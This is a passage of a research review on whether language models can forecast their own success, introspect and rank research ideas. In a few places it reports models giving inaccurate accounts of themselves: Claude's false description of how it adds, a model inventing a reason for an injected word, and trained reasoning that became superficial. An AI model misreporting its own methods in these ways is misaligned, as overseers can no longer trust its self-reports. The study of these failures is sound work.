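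### Confidence before, during and after a task

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

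They also followed ten models through 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, asking for a new forecast after every action and a final one after the model submitted its patch. The forecasts mostly didn't improve as the models learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

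Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy, which could read the project but not run code, estimated the chance of success. Estimates came before the work began, when it was a quarter, half and three-quarters done, and after the patch was complete. In another version, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

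| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident about finished patches, Gemini most of all. Seeing the patch didn't seem to help, since the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model first forecast a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that the agent wouldn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer that saw the patch found the logic sound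 and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

Claude's doubts during the work also didn't predict which tasks it would fail. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17% over the three checkpoints, but it fell slightly more on the tasks Claude solved than on the tasks it failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost. Some of this improvement came from a general drop in confidence. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, and a simple statistical correction of its original estimates gave an ECE of 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests that Claude and Gemini found real faults, but with so few tasks, this pattern too could be chance.

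Confidence stated at the end of a task can be much more informative. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models, including the very large Kimi K2.6, on questions that mostly required long web searches. Each agent stated its confidence at every step. The final statement predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and none had reached 0.70 by the 90% mark.

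Li and colleagues trace this partly to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times on average. Confidence in an approach that the agent later abandons is weak evidence about the final answer. This is a problem for any method that stops an agent early because its confidence is low, since the agent may be about to try something better.

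The difference between an AUROC of 0.85 here and one of 0.51 to 0.58 for finished patches probably has several causes. A search agent that finds a page matching every clue has good evidence of success, while a reviewer that can't run a patch can judge it only by how it looks. The search agents also judged their own runs as they went, whereas the code reviewers were fresh copies that hadn't written the patches.

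Newer models are still overconfident, though some much less so. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, was overconfident by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

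GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier set, 0.21 against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But it solved 72.8% of those tasks on average, and a forecast of 72.8% for every task would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20.

Developers often don't publish such figures for their new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the release reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

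### Choices instead of stated confidence

A model loses nothing by stating a wrong forecast, so some researchers look at what a model does when wrong forecasts reduce its earnings. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. A success earned $1, a failure lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Each model could do about half of the tasks offered to it, so a model that took every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts when deciding whether to take the next one.

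Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted nearly every contract at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do. That ability, measured by AUROC, didn't improve. A model that accepts 70% of the contracts it can do and 30% of those it can't earns 20 cents per contract (0.5 × 70% − 0.5 × 30%). If it accepts nearly everything, it earns almost nothing, however well its confidence separates the two groups. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, but those forecasts were too high.

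Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from experiments on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a trial that seems too hard. Ackerman did not use models' stated confidence, because models can imitate the human introspection in their training data.

In the *Delegate Game*, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible between them. Beforehand, it sees how the teammate did on similar questions. A model that knows its own limits should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. Ackerman compares these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test.

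A model could also succeed by noticing which questions look hard in general. Ackerman therefore calculates how strongly the choices correlate with the earlier results after allowing for surface features such as topic, length and human-rated difficulty. The highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Many models had correlations reliably above zero, newer ones more often, but few did on all four sets.

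For some models, Ackerman could also measure how uncertain the model was when it first answered, using the probabilities it gave each option. The models' choices followed this uncertainty more closely, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models therefore seem to have an internal signal of confidence that affects their choices, but the signal doesn't predict their mistakes very well. Models also relied heavily on surface cues, and nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those.

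A model can delegate far too much or too little and still delegate the right questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on these games, distinguishes how much a model delegates from how well it chooses what to delegate. It found that Grok 3 delegated too many questions and GPT-4.1 too few, which lowers the team's score regardless of what the model knows about itself. In the full study, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than the stronger team member would have done alone, on two of the four sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

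Ackerman's *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It doesn't see the old answer but must give a different one, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so in a separate run Ackerman tells them that the old answer was lost and asks them to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in that run and 60% in the game, it has made half of the possible improvement (40 points out of 80).

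No model managed more than about half. A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking something implausible or adding noise, so Ackerman checked for signs of each. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did well on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that none of these methods explained. The models that did well in this game often did not do well at delegating, so knowing one's chance of being right and knowing what one will say may be separate abilities.

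### When confidence follows the task or the clock

An agent can get a high AUROC without insight into its current attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows this with agents that play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and state at every step how confident they are that they will finish the task.

The number of steps already taken can confound the measurement. Failed attempts often continue until the agent runs out of steps, so most late steps belong to failures. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50. A rule that assigns lower confidence at each step, using no information about the task, gets an AUROC of 0.90 when every step of the success is compared with every step of the failure. In the real data, a rule of this kind beat the agents' stated confidence over whole episodes. It did no better than chance over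 the first three steps, so Hathidara relies mainly on those steps.

Differences in task difficulty can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard one. If it states 90% confidence in every attempt at the easy task and 10% in every attempt at the hard one, the AUROC for all twenty attempts is 0.90, even though the agent cannot tell which attempts at either task will fail. Comparing only attempts at the same task gives an AUROC of 0.50.

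Hathidara calls these *between-task* and *within-task* AUROC. Before any special training, an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83 between tasks and 0.61 within tasks over the first three steps. The agent was fairly good at identifying which chores it could do, but only slightly better than chance at identifying whether a given attempt was going well.

An agent deciding which bugs to take on can use between-task discrimination, but one choosing between test-first and read-first for a particular bug needs to know which attempt at that bug is more likely to succeed. An AUROC calculated over many different bugs may reveal very little about whether the agent knows this. Most of the AUROC figures above, including the 0.85 for web searches, mix the two kinds of knowledge.

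### Whether training improves self-knowledge

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained only to predict text are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the usual later training to follow instructions and please human raters makes their calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to build models that guess.

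Training aimed at self-knowledge can improve it considerably. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model, tested each one on trivia questions and on whether it knew the answers, and repeatedly moved the model's weights towards those of the best copies. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer it said it knew, nothing for a wrong answer it said it knew, and 1 point when it said it didn't know, whether the answer was right or wrong. If they had rewarded only accurate self-reports, a model could have scored perfectly by deliberately getting every answer wrong and saying it didn't know the answers.

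This raised the type-2 d' of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the commercial models. The model's accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, which can raise type-2 d' by itself. But the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point, so higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The improvement also carried over to other sets of questions, other languages and invented facts the model had just learned.

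Hathidara trained the ALFWorld agent by rewarding it for confidence that matched the outcome of each attempt. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the form of the reward. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Discrimination also improved, as the share of the agent's most confident early steps that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

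Nearly all of this improvement was in telling easy tasks from hard ones. Within-task AUROC showed no reliable change on ALFWorld. In TextWorld, a different text game, it rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole episodes. At least in ALFWorld, the trained agent got better at identifying which tasks to turn down, but not at predicting which of its attempts at a task would work.

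## Does a model know its own methods better than an outsider could?

A bug-fixing agent that correctly predicts it will fail to fix a bug may know something about itself, or it may have noticed only that the bug looks hard, which anyone reading the bug report could notice. Calibration and AUROC can't distinguish between these because either explanation would lead to accurate forecasts.

*Privileged access* is knowledge a system has of itself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. To test a model for it, researchers need a second model as the outsider. Both models are given the same evidence about how the first one behaves, then predict what the first one will do in new situations. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be using something the outsider doesn't have. If the outsider does just as well, the shared evidence is enough to explain the predictions.

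If an outsider can judge an agent's methods from a record of its attempts as well as the agent can, the agent doesn't need to introspect to improve. It could read the record itself, or a different model could do the judging.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model about answers it would give, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an odd or even number, or what the second character of its reply would be. The model had to respond without writing out any steps. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. The final test used sets of questions that neither model had seen in training.

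Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored only 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the gap wasn't simply due to GPT-4o being a worse predictor. Extra training examples hardly improved the outsider's predictions. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, predicted itself less than one percentage point better than an outsider did.

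Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly followed the change.

They suggest that a model does this by *self-simulation*. Asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", the network might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would also explain the models' failures. They did no better than guessing the most common answer at predicting the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. A network can't work through a whole film review internally before it gives a one-word answer. Most problem-solving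 strategies also take many steps, so these failures are probably a better guide to a model's knowledge of its strategies than the successes are.

The advantage also disappeared when a model had to predict whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than other models can merely because they differ from it. Similarly, a person might predict an identical twin's choices by asking what they would choose themselves, without any access to the twin's mind. A fair comparison therefore needs an outside model that is very similar to the one being predicted. The study's 21 open models included some that differed only in the random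 numbers their training started from.

They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. They compared the probabilities the model gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and they asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

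Most models judged grammar accurately, both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned. But a model's answers correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation with its own never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense text with no right answer.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves and compared models that were quite different from each other. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed comes closest to comparing nearly identical models, since the old and new versions share most of their weights, but no outside model was trained to predict the new version. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes from both sets of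 results that models predict themselves better than other models can, because they have access to their own learned concepts. On this reading, the advantage doesn't require a model to be aware of its own processing.

Later experiments examined the causes of a model's behaviour, which is closer to examining its methods. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code, and it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

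They collected many such cases and trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict which edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training greatly improved Qwen's predictions about itself, so models can learn to anticipate what drives their behaviour, but the useful information seems to have been in the training examples.

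*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a case in which an outsider predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did. When models were shown a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in other tests, their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the main contrary result. Models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their later behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. However, the outside explainers came from different model families, so the same objection about similarity applies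 here.

### A shared sense of what is hard

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked whether models know which particular questions they can answer. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition maths and scientific programming. For each question, the model first gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as a background passage or a worked solution. Separately, it attempted the question.

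On general knowledge questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no". The pattern was weaker for academic and legal questions, and the method's statistical assumptions did not hold for maths and programming.

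The shared scale was only a rough guide to real difficulty. Its correlation with how hard the general knowledge questions proved to be was 0.59 across all of them, but fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, failed, said yes or said no. The models could tell very easy questions from very hard ones, but were much less reliable about those in between.

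Moran and Whiting looked for knowledge specific to each model by comparing the models in pairs. Their measure, *pairwise calibration*, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the model that is more confident it can answer a question tends to do better on it, and zero if the difference in confidence is uninformative. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for the harder maths set and 0.072 for the easier one.

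Even high pairwise calibration wouldn't prove that models know their individual strengths. Suppose 100 questions are ordered from easiest to hardest. A strong model solves the first 80 and predicts that it will solve exactly those, while a weak model does the same with the first 40. Their predictions differ on 40 questions, and the model that predicts success solves all of them, so pairwise calibration is perfect. But each model needs to know only the shared order of difficulty and roughly how far along it can get. An outsider could learn both from the models' past scores.

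Comparing two equally strong models rules out this explanation. If both solve 60 questions but not the same 60, their differences in confidence can be informative only if each knows something about its own abilities. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, pairwise calibration disappeared on every set except the easier maths set.

They also took one or two typical models from each set and asked each for its yes-or-no forecast 20 times. The table compares how well three predictors separated each model's successes from its failures, measured by AUROC. The first predictor is how often the model said yes, and the second is the share of all the models that said yes. The third is a simple program that uses features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and words like "maybe" and "wait".

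| Model and questions | Own forecasts | All models' forecasts | Word-counting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, legal contracts | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, academic subjects | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, competition maths | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, harder maths | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, scientific programming | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, general knowledge | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
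| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The group did better than the model's own forecasts in six of the seven cases and about equally well in the other. Averaging many judges usually improves a forecast, so this doesn't prove that the individual models lack self-knowledge. But someone who wants to know whether GPT-4o will solve a maths problem would do better to poll a range of models than to ask GPT-4o repeatedly. The program's results are harder to interpret because it had learned from examples of the model's right and wrong answers, which the model didn't have when it made its forecasts. Still, its success on legal contracts suggests that the reasoning held clues that Gemini's final yes or no didn't reflect.

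A single yes or no could miss a weak signal. In Ackerman's delegation games, some models' choices correlated with their own past results even after controlling for surface features and human ratings of difficulty. But the correlations were small, and a shared sense of which questions are hard for language models could explain part of them, since those aren't always the questions people find hard.

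### When the model solves the problem first

Competition maths seemed to be an exception because pairwise calibration remained there even between models of similar accuracy. Nearly all of that calibration came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem while explaining their confidence, although the prompt asked only for a brief explanation and a yes or no.

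Moran and Whiting define metacognition as judging an ability without exercising it, so they don't count judgments a model makes by trying the problem. That makes sense for a test of introspection, because an outsider watching the model find an answer could learn the same thing about the problem as the model does.

It seems wrong to call this a failure when an agent is choosing what to do next. A programmer who isn't sure whether a method will work often tries it on a small case, and nobody thinks less of the resulting judgement. But if the forecast takes as much work as the task, it can't help the agent decide whether to start. Solving a short maths problem to see whether it is solvable may take seconds, but doing the same for a bug that needs a day's work would take a day.

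Attempting a problem also doesn't always help a model judge its chances of solving it. Between two reasoning models, differences in confidence no longer reliably predicted which would succeed. Moran and Whiting take this as a sign that both models were computing rather than introspecting. But a model that noticed it was stuck would still learn something about its chances, so one might expect its confidence to help predict success. It didn't do so reliably, possibly because a failed attempt often ends in a wrong answer that looks right to the model.

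### Describing a method

A forecast predicts whether a model will succeed, while a report of method describes how it works. The best-known false report of method is Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, which Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) discusses.

An outsider who had never seen inside the network would probably have given the same description, because most textbooks explain addition that way. So even if the description had been true, it would not have been evidence that the model had privileged access to its own methods.

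Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspection:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network. It doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output.
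- *Metacognitive representation*: the network registers that it is in the state before or while it reports this. It doesn't merely turn the state into words.

Claude's account of how it does addition fails the first condition because it is inaccurate. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network meets the first condition but fails the second, because it learned that fact in training. A bug-fixing agent that describes its test-first method by reading its own skill file fails the third, though this is no disadvantage if the agent's task is to improve its instructions.

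The fourth condition is the hardest to test. If researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may reply "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual, because answering yes requires more than a tendency to say "love".

In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a representation of that concept. Lindsey then added this representation to the model's activity in a separate conversation, told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify it. At the best settings,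 Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it gave a reason for having thought of bread. The model seems to have used a trace of its earlier state to answer, but it made up the reason.

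Attempts to find the same ability in smaller open models have had mixed results. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight such models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were at chance level (AUROC 0.5007). In two of the models, however, a simple classifier reading the network's activity detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Untrained models apparently lacked a way to get this information into their answers, and training could provide one.

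Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier question in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a prompt and asked the model which place they had changed, if any. Three small models averaged between 44% and 66% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten places. Zou and colleagues tuned the injections for accuracy and kept only the concepts that each model located best, which may explain much of the difference from Ferrara's result.

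These experiments provide good evidence that some models can sometimes detect a change in their internal state, but very little evidence about strategies. "Dust" is a single concept, present at a known place and strength, while test-first is a sequence of steps that works better on some bugs than on others. Lindsey leaves open whether a model could recognise more complex injected content, such as a proposition, a preference or a tendency to behave in a certain way.

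Knowing that writing a test first suits reproducible bugs means knowing what would happen in certain situations. Lindsey would call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. The closest test Lindsey cites, by Laine and colleagues in 2024, gave models situations in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which one they would follow. Every model did only slightly better than chance.

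### Skills that arrive before the description

A model's description of its own behaviour can improve during training even if nobody trains it to give one. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose washing machines by weighting five attributes, including noise and price. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The training data showed only pairs of products and which one the character preferred.

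The researchers then compared three sets of weights for each character: the true ones, the ones that best explained the model's choices, and the ones the model gave when asked how it had weighed each attribute. The model made its choices and gave its reports in separate conversations, so it couldn't work out the weights from its choices.

The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

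Atkinson and colleagues think the reason may be where the network stores the preferences. A network processes text through a series of layers, and the later version relied on preference information five or six layers earlier than the first version did. When the information appears earlier, more layers remain to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that hadn't learned to report its preferences accurately. Its reports became much more accurate.

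They also looked for a shared cause behind choices and reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that chose equally well. The parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports meet Lindsey's condition of grounding, at least on average, although the two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably.

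The delay may not be general. Atkinson and colleagues saw it in Qwen3-32B but not in Gemma 4 31B, where either both abilities rose together or the reports stayed poor. Even in Qwen, the early reports were much better when the model could reason before answering, perhaps because it could then imagine a few choices and infer the weights from them, as an observer would. The reports don't show privileged access in the strict sense, because anyone with the training examples could calculate the weights. Weighing up washing machines is also a simpler process than fixing a bug.

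Psychologists have also seen children use a strategy before reporting it. In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries* (1998), Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the answer is always the first number. Many children began to answer too quickly to have done the sums, but they still said they had added and subtracted, and reported the shortcut only later.

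The parallel has limits. Siegler and Stern had to infer the unreported shortcut mainly from the children's speed, and a child may describe doing the sums because that seems to be what an adult wants to hear. A child can also notice how quickly they are answering and work out why, whereas Qwen had no record of its choices when it gave its reports. Its reports improved because further training changed its weights, not because it reflected on what it was doing.

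But in both cases the new method was working before the learner could describe it, so the description can't have produced it. A description could still be useful afterwards. A bug-fixing agent that can describe its new method can write it into a skill file, where another agent can use it and a test can show whether it helps.

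## Can a model tell which of its ideas will work before trying them?

A language model can suggest a dozen changes to a neural network's training in a few minutes, but testing just one of them may take days. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, estimate that asking Claude Opus 5 to score 16 proposed experiments costs about $6, while running a typical one costs about $127. An agent with good judgement could score its ideas first and avoid running many of the experiments.

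Suppose an agent has ten ideas and exactly one of them works. The agent ranks the ideas and tries them from the top down until it finds the one that works, and each trial shows reliably whether an idea works. Its *pairwise accuracy* is the chance that it ranks the working idea above any given failing one, which is the same quantity as AUROC. Each of the nine failing ideas costs a trial only if the agent ranks it too high, so:

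expected trials = 1 + 9 × (1 − pairwise accuracy)

| Pairwise accuracy | Expected trials | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5 | 0 |
| 65% | 4.15 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At 80%, the agent needs about half as many trials as it would by guessing. The saving is much smaller when good ideas are common. If five of the ten ideas worked, an agent trying them in random order would find one in 1.8 trials on average, so even a perfect ranking would save less than one trial. Judgement matters more as good ideas become rarer, which seems to happen in practice. In public logs of agents improving the code behind machine-learning papers, *Rehearse* found that 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds but only 43% did from the sixth round onwards.

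### Ideas from published papers

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from conference papers. Each question describes two ideas that the same paper compared, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asks which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Annotators checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers in four rounds. In the last round, they found errors in 2.5% of the labels they reviewed.

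GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on these pairs, even with a search agent that found and summarised related papers. Other leading models of the time, including o3, did about the same. Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards by their results on these same pairs, averaged only 60%. The system's lead over the majority vote amounts to only seven pairs, but the experts' scores show that the task is hard for people too.

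Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that small models can learn to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and kept 869 for testing. They compared each pair on a single benchmark and excluded near-ties. Training on the outcomes raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%.

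In both studies, learning to pick the better idea was easier than learning to explain the choice. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning from cases where it had chosen correctly, it scored only 48%. Mule and colleagues rewarded correct choices when training a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, and it reached about 71%. But in one such version the reasoning shrank to superficial remarks, such as calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

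A model could also do well on these tests by remembering published results. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to have appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and limited the search agent to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. Other researchers had implemented the new ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. The system got 21 right. This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

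Mule and colleagues' main test protects less well against memorised results. No idea appears in both the training and test pairs, but the two sets cover the same years, so Qwen3 and GPT-5 may already have been trained on the test results. A second test used 705 pairs from outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later. The best trained version of Qwen3 scored 49.1% on it and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These lower scores could mean the models had memorised less of the material, but the second test also covers unfamiliar fields and doesn't exclude near-ties. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the best trained version of Qwen3 reached 67.5%. The cut-off date for those pairs suits GPT-4.1 better than Qwen3, which came out in 2025 and may have been trained on some of the papers.

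### Do untrained models beat chance?

Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, while GPT-5's score of 61.1% seems better than chance. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Both studies asked every question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first idea would score zero. A model with no insight but a consistent habit, such as choosing the longer description, could score about 50%.

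The usual accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore at least as high as this strict score:

usual accuracy = strict score + half the share of pairs on which the order changed the answer

Scores can fall considerably when a model must pick the right answer in both orders to get credit for a pair. In one of *Rehearse*'s tests, models judged which of two code changes had improved a program. They gave the same answer in both orders for 82.4% of pairs and were right on 79.5% of those, so their strict score was about 66%, compared with a usual accuracy of about 74%. *Rehearse* reports the 79.5%, which leaves out the pairs on which the models contradicted themselves. GPT-4.1's 51.9% is a strict score, so its usual accuracy would have been near chance only if the order almost never changed its answer.

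Two later studies used tests on which guessing scores 50%. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the data and asked them to compare complete machine-learning programs written by agents. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of proposals from agents' earlier searches and asked models which proposal in each pair had led to the better result.

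| Study | What the models compared | Untrained models | Score | Coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ideas from the same paper | GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 25% |
| Mule and colleagues | Ideas from a leaderboard, without near-ties | GPT-5 | 61.1% | 25% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Complete programs | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.8% and 61.5% | 50% |
| Foster and colleagues | An agent's proposals, without near-ties | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% to 67% | 50% |

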